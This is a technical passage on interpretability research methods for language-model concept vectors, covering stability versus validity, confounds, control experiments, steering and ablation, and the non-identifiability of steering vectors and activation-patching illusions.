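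High directional stability doesn't identify the best layer for steering. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, steering worked best at layer 29 of Gemma and layer 24 of Llama, just before the layers where the vector's direction stabilized. The analysis covers one concept, and the paper calls it exploratory.

The same cosine can measure how much a concept vector's direction changes between checkpoints saved during the network's training. Successive checkpoints share a coordinate system because training changes the weights gradually. As with layers, estimating the vectors from separate halves of the texts prevents shared sampling error from making them look more alike than they are.

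### Comparing separately trained models

One way to compare separate models is to rotate one activation space to fit the other. Given vectors a₁, …, a_K for K concepts in the first model and b₁, …, b_K for the same concepts in the second, the Procrustes method finds the rotation R (reflections allowed) that minimises the sum of |R·aᵢ − bᵢ|². If the spaces have different dimensions, the vectors in the smaller one must first be padded with zeros.

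A good fit on the concepts used to find R proves little. If the K vectors in each model are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, some rotation maps the first model's vectors exactly onto the second's, even if the researcher shuffles the concept names. R therefore has to be found on one set of concepts and tested on another, with near-synonyms kept in the same set.

The alternative is to compute the cosine between every pair of concepts within each model, then use the Spearman correlation to measure how similarly the two models rank the pairs. This needs no alignment, because rotating a model's whole space leaves these cosines unchanged. For 1,036 concepts there are 536,130 pairs.

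Scherbakov and colleagues describe the geometry of their 1,036 concept vectors as shared across models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Relations among concepts can also stay stable when the individual directions change. *The Concept Allocation Zone* cites a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that the geometry of their emotion vectors stays similar across much of the model's depth. This could be true even if every vector rotated from layer to layer.

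A high correlation over half a million pairs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the pairs come from only 1,036 vectors, and in Qwen3-8B four directions account for half of the vectors' total squared length. If two models share a few broad contrasts, such as kind versus cruel, most of the cosines will have a similar order even if the finer relations differ. Lim and colleagues cite a 2026 study of model representations in which most of the apparent agreement on overall similarity vanished after calibration, while agreement on each item's nearest neighbours remained. The corresponding test for concept vectors is to list each concept's ten nearest concepts in both models and count how many appear in both lists. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the other 1,035 concepts would share about 0.1 concepts on average.

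Shared text could explain much of the remaining agreement. Every model's vectors come from the same stories, so odd wording in the loyalty stories affects the loyalty vector in all of them. Using a separate set of stories for each model would remove this source of agreement. The models' training data is harder to separate, because large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. If people write about honesty and loyalty in similar contexts, models trained on that text will tend to place the two concepts close together.

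A researcher can measure part of this effect by computing the same pairwise cosines from word counts or static word vectors. Suppose the cosines from two models have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with the cosines from words alone. The partial correlation, which removes what the word-based cosines predict, is

(0.95 − 0.90²) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.74.

If the correlations with the word-based cosines were 0.97, it would be only 0.15. In the first case, the models agree on much that simple word statistics do not capture, while in the second, nearly all their agreement could come from the vocabulary.

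## When a stable direction is not the named concept

In psychology, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Stability tests measure the reliability of a concept vector. A highly reliable vector may still represent message length or a writer's habits instead of the named concept.

### Why more data does not help

We can split δ, the limit on which a difference-in-means vector converges, into two parts:

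δ = a·c + b·f.

Here c is the direction in which the activations move when only the concept changes, f is the direction for a confound, and both have length 1. The numbers a and b measure how far apart the poles are along c and f. Adding examples reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the ratio of a to b.

Suppose a and b are both 1, and c and f are perpendicular. The cosine between δ and c is then 1/√2, or 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If the summed variance T is 20, the noise ratio is T/|δ|² = 10, which gives these values:

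| Examples per pole | Agreement of two independent estimates | Cosine to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.71 |

Split-half agreement approaches 1, while the cosine to the concept never rises above 0.71.

A confound can make a vector more stable, because it adds to the length of δ. Without the confound in this example, |δ|² would be 1 and the noise ratio 20, so the agreement at 90 examples would be 0.82 instead of 0.90. A researcher who matches the poles more carefully may therefore see the agreement fall even though the vector has improved. Choosing a layer by agreement alone favours layers where a confound is strong.

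### A sentiment vector that measured length

Said and colleagues found a clear case of this in AfroLlama's activations for Yoruba messages, averaged over all tokens. Choosing the layer with the highest split-half agreement would have selected layer 2, where the sentiment vector scored 0.943. That is higher than any of their English results on test topics, though it is probably somewhat inflated because it comes from the ten topics used to choose the layer. The absolute cosine between this vector and a vector for sentence length was 0.997, an angle of about 4 degrees.

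To make the length vector, they averaged the activations of the pleased and annoyed messages in each pair, which largely cancels the effect of mood. They then contrasted the pairs above the median word count with those below it. A layer passed their check if the absolute cosine between the sentiment and length vectors, which they call the length overlap, was below 0.15. They chose the passing layer with the highest agreement.

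The first token may explain the extreme overlap. In many language models it has an enormous activation that hardly depends on the text, and Said and colleagues included special tokens in their averages. Averaging over L tokens keeps 1/L of that activation. If the activation has length 1,000, it contributes 50 to the average of a 20-token message and 40 to that of a 25-token message. This difference of 10 along one fixed direction could outweigh every other difference between the messages. If one pole's messages were consistently longer, the sentiment and length vectors would then both lie along that direction. Repeating the analysis without the first token would test this explanation.

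The results also depend on the cut-off for the overlap. For AfroLlama on Yoruba, no layer passed at 0.15, but layer 32 passed at 0.20 and had an agreement of 0.385 on the test topics. The chosen layer stayed the same at every cut-off from 0.10 to 0.25 in 16 of the 24 combinations of model, language and token choice. In the other eight, it changed or no layer passed at some cut-offs.

A fixed cut-off is also too lenient for noisy vectors, because noise lowers the cosine between two estimates. Suppose vectors estimated from independent samples would have a cosine of 0.2 for sentiment and 0.8 for length. A true cosine of 0.35 between sentiment and length would then be measured as 0.35 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.14, and pass. The cut-off can be too strict when a few high-variance directions make unrelated vectors overlap. If the cosines between unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of 0.15, about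 a third of harmless layers will fail. Correcting for attenuation helps with the first problem, and vectors computed from shuffled labels provide a reference level for the second.

Some overlap may belong to the concept itself, since a network's direction for annoyance could have a component along its direction for length. To test this, one can give the two poles messages of equal length. This makes b zero, so any overlap that remains after allowing for noise comes from c or from another confound.

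### Tests with a known answer

Measuring validity directly requires knowing c. Researchers can arrange this by adding a concept to the inputs, generating artificial activations, or training a network to put the concept in a chosen place.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) added concepts to images and compared ordinary probe vectors, which they call filter-based CAVs, with pattern-based CAVs. A probe predicts the label from the activations, while a pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each coordinate of the activations from the label. With two poles, the pattern-based CAV is the difference-in-means vector.

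The simplest examples have two dimensions. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the rest is noise. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 makes the difference in means 1,000 times longer along that coordinate, but makes logistic regression's weight on it 1,000 times smaller. The probe vector then points almost entirely along the second coordinate, unless its weight there was exactly zero.

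Correlated noise also turns the probe vector away from the concept, as in the earlier example with two correlated coordinates. Pahde and colleagues added noise with variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ) to background noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The linear reading with the least noise then uses the weights (1, w), where

w = −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos²τ).

With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.1, w is −0.83, so this vector lies 40 degrees from the concept. As the sample grows, unpenalised logistic regression converges on the same direction, so the probe vector becomes more stable, but the 40-degree gap remains.

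An error like this can produce a false TCAV result. Pahde and colleagues used a classifier that responds to movement along (1, −1) and a concept that lies along (1, 1), so the concept does not affect the classifier's output. The difference-in-means vector correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the probe vector gave a sensitivity that varied with the angle of the noise, even though the classifier stayed the same.

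For their experiments on real networks, they used three sets of images:

- 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with a printed timestamp added to 1 per cent of the melanoma images
- 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, with extra brightness in 20 per cent of the images from one age group
- computer-drawn birds in ten classes, where one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defines each class and the other parts vary at random

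For each image, the researchers subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it and treated the difference as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three image sets, the difference-in-means vector had a higher average cosine to these true directions than the weight vector of a support vector machine, although the support vector machine separated the poles better. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled images, probe vectors quickly became less accurate as directions, while the difference-in-means vector changed little.

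This comparison favours the difference in means, because the true direction is a displacement, whereas a probe vector is designed to detect a concept. Pahde and colleagues accept that a probe may be better for detection. Their result matters when researchers use a probe vector as a displacement, as TCAV does. In the bird images, the network has to use the part that defines the class, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference in means gave the largest possible deviation from 0.5. The probe vectors gave smaller deviations, although most of the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on unseen images. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

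The advantage of the difference in means does not extend to confounds. The proof that added noise leaves the difference unbiased assumes that the noise is independent of the labels and so averages out in both poles, but a confound is by definition related to the labels.

Some confounds come from how a researcher defines the poles. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) generated artificial activations for image patches that each contained one of three concepts. Each activation was a constant plus a weighted sum of the three concept directions (s₁, s₂ and s₃) and two irrelevant directions. The weight was between 2.75 and 5 for the concept in the patch and between 0 and 2.25 for the other two concepts.

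In these data, a patch that contains the first concept never contains the second or third. A vector for "first concept against the rest" therefore also captures the absence of the other two. A calculation that is not in the paper shows the size of the effect. With equal numbers of patches for each concept, the difference in means converges on

2.75·s₁ − 1.375·s₂ − 1.375·s₃.

If the three directions were perpendicular, its cosine to s₁ would be 0.82, however many patches the researcher used.

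Doumanoglou and colleagues found the same problem with a related estimator, which uses the covariance between the activations and the concept's true weight. They solved it by using only patches that contained the concept. Among those patches, the concept's weight varied independently of the other two, and the estimated directions matched the true ones. The kettle shop could do something similar by comparing very annoyed messages with slightly annoyed ones, provided length and topic don't also vary with the degree of annoyance.

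Their full method uses no labels and learns two vectors per concept, one for reading it and one for the direction that encodes it. On the artificial data, it identified every patch correctly and recovered the encoding directions. They then removed the part of the training objective that keeps each reading vector at right angles to the other concepts' encoding vectors. The method still identified the patches, but its typical error in estimating concept weights rose from 0.06 to 0.31 and the encoding vectors became less accurate, so even perfect classification on artificial data does not guarantee the right direction.

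For real image networks, where the true directions are unknown, they used an indirect check. They changed the pixels of an image containing the concept to increase the reading, and recorded which way the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 per cent of the encoding vectors had a cosine above 0.7 with this movement. That is evidence that the two vectors in each pair belong together, though 0.7 is a lenient threshold. The check does not test whether the concept has the right name.

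In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose the direction themselves. They trained 60 small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then rebuild it) to represent colours with four numbers each. During training, an extra term pulled examples labelled "red" towards (1, 0, 0, 0). They labelled only about 83 of the 96,064 examples, but red ended up in the intended place in all 60 runs.

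One test of the result was to remove the red axis. In the model chosen for its selectivity, projecting out the axis raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the error for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white unchanged. Permanently setting the weights for that dimension to zero raised the error for red by 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan, the opposite colour, by 0.34. In a second design, training also pushed all examples away from the red axis, and deleting the dimension then left cyan intact. An axis can therefore carry other information even when training has assigned it to one concept.

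The extra term specified the same axis in all 60 runs, so their agreement shows only that the term worked. The experiment also tested removal. It did not test whether a vector estimated from examples would lie along that axis, which could be checked simply by comparing the difference in means between red and other colours with (1, 0, 0, 0).

Failing a known-answer test is stronger evidence that a method is poor than passing is that it is good. If a method misses a known direction in eight dimensions, there is little reason to trust it in four thousand. Success depends on conditions that an ordinary language model may not meet, such as a concept that can change without anything else changing. A researcher can print a timestamp on a picture and leave the rest of it alone, but rewriting an honest story as a dishonest one changes many words and often the plot. Fraser and Wielopolski also expect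 language to be harder than colour, because similarity depends on context and people disagree about labels. Their longer-term targets include transformers the size of GPT-2.

### Controls for stable artefacts

When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can test whether a meaningless label or an untrained network gives an equally stable vector. The controls below expose different artefacts.

Shuffling the labels at random cannot expose a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and the confound as well as the link between the labels and the concept. A restricted shuffle is more informative. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the annoyed messages and 20 per cent of the pleased ones came through a web form, and the difference in means was c + 0.6f. Suppose the researcher swaps mood labels only among form messages and only among emails. The shuffled poles still contain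 80 and 20 per cent form messages, but they contain 68 and 32 per cent annoyed ones. Their difference in means averages

0.36c + 0.6f.

Subtracting this from the original vector leaves 0.64c, which points along the concept alone. The subtraction works if the form has the same effect on pleased and annoyed messages, and it removes only the confound the researcher named.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), during a debate about whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own ability to learn. They gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can do well only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control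 task.

The same idea can test a concept vector for leakage between halves of the data. Give each topic in the kettle shop's inbox a random label, so that all messages about burnt-out kettles might count as "pleased". Suppose the variance between topics is 1, the variance between messages on one topic is 4, and each half of the data has four messages on every topic. The expected split-half agreement is then about

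1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5.

With 36 messages per topic in each half, the expected agreement between halves rises to 0.9, although the labels are still arbitrary. Putting all of a topic's messages in the same half brings the expected agreement back to about zero. The real vector's agreement means little unless it clearly exceeds that of the control vectors under the same split.

Repeating the test on an untrained network shows whether the result depends on anything the model learned. Even with random weights, a network turns different words into different activations, so poles with different vocabularies can give a stable vector. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem with SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the features received automated interpretability scores similar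 to those of features from trained models.

To apply this control to a concept vector, the researcher runs the same texts through a randomly initialised copy of the model and repeats the whole procedure. The two networks share no coordinates, so their vectors can't be compared directly, and the comparison should use split-half agreement and accuracy instead. Vectors from the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues would probably score well in an untrained network, since word counts alone separated most of their poles. If the trained model scores clearly higher, training contributed something, but it could still be a confound such as formality.

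### When a real feature gives an unstable vector

A concept vector can be unstable even when the network represents the concept, because the sample may be too small, the concept may occupy several dimensions, or its direction may differ between contexts.

When probe vectors vary because the sample is small, the remedy is more data. Zhao and colleagues instead modeled the variation among their 1,000 probe vectors by fitting a normal distribution to each coordinate, treating the coordinates as independent. They then drew new vectors within one standard deviation of the mean and interpreted the resulting set as a subspace that represents the concept.

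Resampling produces a cloud of vectors even when the concept has exactly one direction. Each vector came from 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions. If sampling error causes the cloud, using four times as many independent descriptions should cut its width by about half, while a concept that occupies several dimensions would still occupy them. Without this comparison, the width of the cloud is better read as uncertainty about one vector.

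A concept with several dimensions can produce very different vectors. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the vector from Monday to Thursday and the vector from Tuesday to Friday differ by 51 degrees. Both are accurate and lie in the same plane. As with unstable dictionary features, the subspace may be reproducible even when the individual directions are not.

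Differences between contexts have a similar effect. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that steering with a single difference-in-means vector assumes the same shift everywhere in activation space. They point out that adding this vector turns one normal distribution into another with the least movement only if the two have the same covariance. Their method divides each pole's activations into clusters, matches the clusters between the poles, and steers each input with a weighted mixture of the cluster-to-cluster shifts.

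They support the idea with two-dimensional maps of activations from Llama and Qwen models, and with examples of harmful instructions that fall into coherent groups. The maps alone are weak evidence, because they used k-means, which divides any set of points into as many clusters as the researcher requests. The coherent groups are more persuasive, though instructions on one subject may be grouped together because they share that subject, not because they share a distinct form of harmfulness.

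Suppose annoyance shifts the activations along (1, 0) in messages about delivery and along (0, 1) in messages about leaks. If 80 per cent of the messages in both poles are about delivery, the difference in means is (0.8, 0.2). If only 20 per cent of them are about delivery, it is (0.2, 0.8). These vectors would be 62 degrees apart even with unlimited data. Random halves of either collection would give almost the same direction, because both halves have the same mixture of topics.

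To separate the effect of context from noise, a researcher can estimate a vector within each context and measure its split-half agreement there. If the vectors are stable within contexts but still differ between them after correction for noise, the direction depends on context. If they are unstable even within contexts, the researcher needs more data before drawing a conclusion.

### What "real feature" means

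Whether stability is evidence of a "real feature" depends on what "real feature" means. Some researchers hold that training gives a network definite units, each with its own direction, whether or not anyone finds them. Doumanoglou and colleagues, for example, describe encoding and decoding as a hidden mechanism that emerges from training and that their method can recover. On this view, an estimate that points along a unit should reappear in fresh data, so a vector that stays unstable despite plenty of data from one context probably does not represent a single unit. A stable vector may also not represent one, because a fixed mixture such as c + f reappears as reliably as c.

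Others regard directions as a useful way to break up the activations, without assuming that one set is correct. Paulo and Belrose drew this conclusion about SAEs after finding that separate training runs on the same data produced different features. On this view, stability shows that other researchers can rebuild the same tool and that a result does not depend on a single training run, but it does not show that a different set of directions is wrong. The right choice depends on the purpose, and even a somewhat unstable vector may be good enough for sorting messages.

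A concept vector can also be seen as a statistic of a dataset and a model, like the average height of a population. The limit δ exists for any two sets of texts, including sets with arbitrary labels. The survey by Lee and colleagues comes close to this position when it ties claims about linear representation to a stated model and dataset. On this view, stability shows that the estimate is close to its limiting value for that dataset and recipe, but not whether the statistic should be called "sentiment".

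Someone who believes in definite units could say that the Yoruba vector corresponds to a real unit, perhaps one for length, but was given the wrong name. Someone looking for a useful decomposition would call it a good measure of length and a poor measure of mood. As a statistic, it may be an accurate estimate of the average difference between the pleased and annoyed messages.

The views differ more over the 29-degree rotation that Scherbakov and colleagues found between vectors computed from two language models' stories. If honesty has one definite direction in the network that reads the stories, at least one of the two vectors must differ from it. If the vectors are tools, the better one is whichever works better on the texts at hand. If they are statistics, each set of stories has its own mean difference, and both estimates can be correct.

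## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A concept vector can be stable and track the right concept without influencing what the model writes, because later layers may not use it. Researchers test for this influence by changing the activations along the vector while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

### Adding the vector and projecting it out

Steering adds the vector to the activations. With u for the vector scaled to length 1 and s for the size of the push, each activation h becomes

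h + s·u.

Scherbakov and colleagues set s to a fraction α of the average activation length at the layer, so the same α changes activations by a similar proportion in different layers and models. Directional ablation replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which sets the component along u to zero. Because zero may be an unusual value for that component, a gentler version sets it to its average by using h − ((h − m)·u)u, where m is the mean activation over both poles.

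Let B be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log odds that the model's reply begins with a complaint, and let g be the gradient of B with respect to h. For small changes to h, steering changes B by about s(g·u), and ablation changes it by about −(h·u)(g·u).

The effects of steering and ablation both depend on g·u, how strongly the behaviour responds to movement along u. Ablation also depends on h·u, the component already present in the activation. Steering can therefore work along a direction where ordinary activations are close to zero and ablation would have almost no effect. A successful ablation is therefore better evidence than successful steering that the model normally uses the direction. A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere, or a noisy estimate of u may have left much of the mean difference in place.

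The size of the push matters too. For a difference-in-means vector v, the averages of the two poles are |v| apart along u. A push of that length moves the average annoyed activation to the same position along u as the average pleased one. A much longer push produces activations that no real message would.

### Controls

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of that size changes the behaviour |
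| Vectors from shuffled labels, rescaled to the same length | Any push along high-variance directions changes the behaviour |
| Vectors for related concepts, such as sadness or rudeness | The effect is broader than the named concept |
| Several strengths in both directions, and zero | The effect depends on one lucky setting |
| Scores for fluency and relevance | The behaviour changed because the text broke down |

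Random vectors are the easiest control to beat. Their effects on B average zero, with a standard deviation of s|g|/√d. At d = 4,096, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to g has an effect 6.4 standard deviations above zero. Shuffled-label vectors are harder to beat, but they need rescaling to the length of the real vector. Shuffling cancels most of the difference between the two averages, so with a noise ratio of 10 and 100 examples per pole, they are only about 30 per cent as long as the real vector and would give a weaker push.

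The same vectors serve as controls for ablation, where their length doesn't matter. The equivalent of the fluency check is to test whether the model still predicts unrelated text as well as it did before ablation.

Scherbakov and colleagues steered three instruction-tuned models with 1,035 of their concept pairs. For each pair, they used 24 prompts that concerned the theme but favoured neither pole. They steered towards each pole in turn, at every layer in the middle third of the model and at strengths (α) of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. A language model then gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, and at the best layer and strength it averaged 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B.

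Pushing the model both ways along the direction is useful because text that has only broken down will not express opposite concepts. In one example, a user asked Qwen to explain why it was better than similar systems. When pushed towards honesty about its limits, Qwen offered to explain its limitations, and when pushed the opposite way, it boasted about the awards it had won.

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of the three scores is low, so incoherent text cannot score well. But the result should still be compared with unsteered answers to the same prompts. A fluent, relevant answer scores 1.5 if the judge rates the concept as partly expressed and 0 if it rates the concept as absent. An average of 1.2 could therefore be a large gain or no gain, depending on how often unsteered answers already express the concept.

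### Does a stable vector steer better?

The average scores for the 1,035 pairs don't show whether stability matters, because nearly all of those vectors were very stable. Braun (2025) studied more varied cases in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality.

For each question, Braun took the model's activation with the answer that showed the behaviour appended, and subtracted the activation with the other answer appended. The steering vector was the average of 250 of these differences. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured the change in the logit difference. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities.) On average, steering favoured the answer that showed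 the behaviour, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the 36 sets.

Steering worked better on sets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured by the mean cosine between each difference and the steering vector. On sets with a higher mean cosine, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. Steering also tended to work better when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the steering vector.

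This measure is related to the noise ratio, as a calculation that is not in the thesis shows. If the individual differences all have about the same length L and the steering vector has length |v|, their mean cosine is |v|/L. The noise ratio for matched pairs is then

k = (L/|v|)² − 1.

Braun reports that L/|v| averages close to 2 for the most steerable sets and more than 4 for the least steerable. The middle four rows of this table follow from those two values.

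| | Most steerable sets | Least steerable sets |
|---|---|---|
| L/\|v\| | about 2 | above 4 |
| Mean cosine of one difference to the vector | 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| Noise ratio k | 3 | above 15 |
| Agreement of independent vectors, 10 pairs each | 0.77 | below 0.40 |
| Agreement of independent vectors, 250 pairs each | 0.99 | below 0.94 |
| Questions moved the wrong way | 9.5–22.5% | around half |

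A vector from one of the least steerable sets could therefore agree with a new estimate at a cosine of about 0.9 and still move half the answers the wrong way. More data stabilizes the average without making the individual differences more alike. Agreement between vectors is a useful predictor of steering only when each vector comes from the same small number of examples, because almost every vector is stable with large samples. Braun's results fit this, since the vectors for the more steerable sets stabilized faster as the number of pairs grew from 10 to 100.

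The length of the vectors probably exaggerates the relationship. Braun added each vector at its natural length, multiplied by the same strengths for every set. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is shorter, so the least steerable sets were also steered with shorter vectors. This can explain a small effect, but not why half the answers moved the wrong way, because the sign of a small effect doesn't depend on the vector's length. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much of the relationship is due to length.

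Stability did not predict which kind of prompt would produce the best steering vectors. Braun compared seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. When those prompts did not include an answer, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 to the full-data vector for most sets. Yet no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. A likely reason for the high stability is that the instructions differ between the poles in the same way in each pair, which makes the vector more stable in the way a confound does.

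All these results come from one model and questions with two fixed answers. Longer, freely written replies may behave differently.

### Why behaviour cannot single out a vector

Even a strong steering effect does not identify the vector that caused it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues this using the Jacobian J, a matrix with a row for each token the model can produce and a column for each coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate.

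1. For a small push of strength s, steering with v changes the logits by about sJv.
2. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that J sends to zero, so Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect.
4. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so infinitely many directions have the same effect as v, and the model's output cannot show which of them is the right one.

For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, steering with (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 5) has the same effect, even though (1, 5) is 79 degrees from (1, 0).

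The algebra is correct, but it requires that a suitable v₀ exists. A language model's Jacobian has perhaps 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and a matrix of that shape may not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ has to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share a large set of such vectors, but they estimate its size from the activations instead of the Jacobian. Using 200 prompts, they found that activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in a Llama model, and along 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model.

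These counts don't show which directions have no effect on the output. Changing an activation along a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary may still strongly affect later layers. The number of prompts also limits the result. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations from 200 prompts could vary along at most 199 directions, so most of the space would show no variation in any model.

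Most steering experiments measure one behaviour, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Let g be the average gradient of that measure with respect to the steered activations. Adding any vector perpendicular to g to the steering vector v leaves the score unchanged to first order, so one score cannot separate v from these alternatives. The perpendicular vectors form a subspace of d − 1 of the d dimensions, and each additional score reduces the dimension of the undetectable subspace by at most one.

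The concept vector is well defined, because the difference in means has one limiting value for a given model, layer and source of texts. But a behavioural effect alone cannot establish that the model uses this vector as a variable in its computation, because other vectors would have had the same effect.

### How strong is the evidence for equivalence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed difference-in-means vectors from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector at right angles to each, and compared the texts the models wrote with the original and altered vectors. For formality, politeness and humour, they scored the texts using lists of marker words and features of style. Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, averaged between 0.05 and 0.16. Values below 0.2 conventionally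 count as negligible. Their tests also covered truthfulness and agreeableness.

The paper does not report the length of v, so the relative size of the addition is unknown. If the added vector has length 1, how far it turns v depends on the length of v.

| Length of v | Turn from adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45° |
| 5 | 11° |
| 10 | 6° |
| 20 | 3° |

The paper reports that the perturbed vector has about the same length as the original. Adding a vector at right angles to the original always increases the length, so unless the result was rescaled, the lengths could be this close only if the added vector was small. Nearly identical behaviour would then be unsurprising.

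Another result raises the possibility that steering did nothing. The random perpendicular vector alone scored 96 to 102 per cent as high as v. If that vector had no effect on the output, using it alone should have given the same score as no steering. The ratio would be near 100 per cent if neither vector changed the score. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute some of their results to scores near the top of the scale, which would also hide any effect. To tell whether steering had an effect, one would need the scores for unsteered text, which the paper does not give as numbers.

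A small d also isn't enough to show that two vectors have equivalent effects. A researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With 100 prompts per vector, each treated as one independent observation in each group, the interval extends about 0.28 on either side of the observed d. The acceptable difference also has to be small compared with the effect of steering. If v raises a trait by only 0.1 standard deviations over unsteered text, a d of 0.1 between the two vectors is as large as v's entire effect.

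In an experiment on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisier classifiers, but noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which would normally make d smaller.

A separate test used a perpendicular vector as long as v, which gives a turn of 45 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far this addition moved the logits, then divided by the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of the same length. The ratios were 0.49 to 0.90, and they took values below 1 as support for equivalence. But the ratio should be below 1 in any model. If a random vector moves the logits by a distance a, and v moves them by b in an unrelated direction, the ratio is

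a / √(a² + b²).

The reported values imply that the added vector affected the output, moving the logits between 0.6 and 2 times as far as v did.

Braun's comparison of prompt types is better evidence that different vectors can steer similarly. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86, yet all of them steered in the intended direction on average, and by similar amounts. Despite the similar averages, the vectors had different effects on individual questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the rank correlation between these effects was negative.

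### Dormant pathways

Steering can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. The best-known version of this problem concerns activation patching, in which researchers run a model on a base text and a source text and copy part of an activation from the source run into the base run. Patching along one direction u replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + ((h_s − h_b)·u)u,

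where h_s is the source activation. If the output changes to match the source text, the usual conclusion is that u carries the relevant information.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, uses a small network to show how this can go wrong. Suppose a network of this kind turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is zero for every input, so the network uses h₃.

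For a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), and the outputs are 1 and 3. Patching along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base values to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3. The patch looks completely successful, even though u has no h₃ component. It used the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which does affect the output but is always 0 without patching.

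The paper gives two checks for this illusion. The first removes the part of u that does not affect the output and patches along what remains. Here that leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the output stays at 1, which reveals the illusion. If patching had still changed the output, that would have been evidence against an illusion. The second check compares how much the activations vary along the two parts of u. A part that affects the output but barely varies is dormant.

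In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include explanations that most researchers would find reasonable.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that a similar problem can arise without a completely dormant unit. They compare patching along a direction with patching the whole activation, and prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

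For a single pair of texts, let Δ = h_s − h_b and let θ be the angle between Δ and the gradient g of the output. Patching the whole activation has an effect of |g||Δ|cos θ. Patching along a unit vector u has an effect of (g·u)(u·Δ), which is largest when u lies halfway between g and Δ. The maximum is

|g||Δ|(1 + cos θ)/2.

In the small network, g is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (2, 0, 2), so the angle θ between them is 72 degrees. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 2, while patching only along the best single direction changes it by 4.16. Patching the rest of the activation would change it by −2.16.

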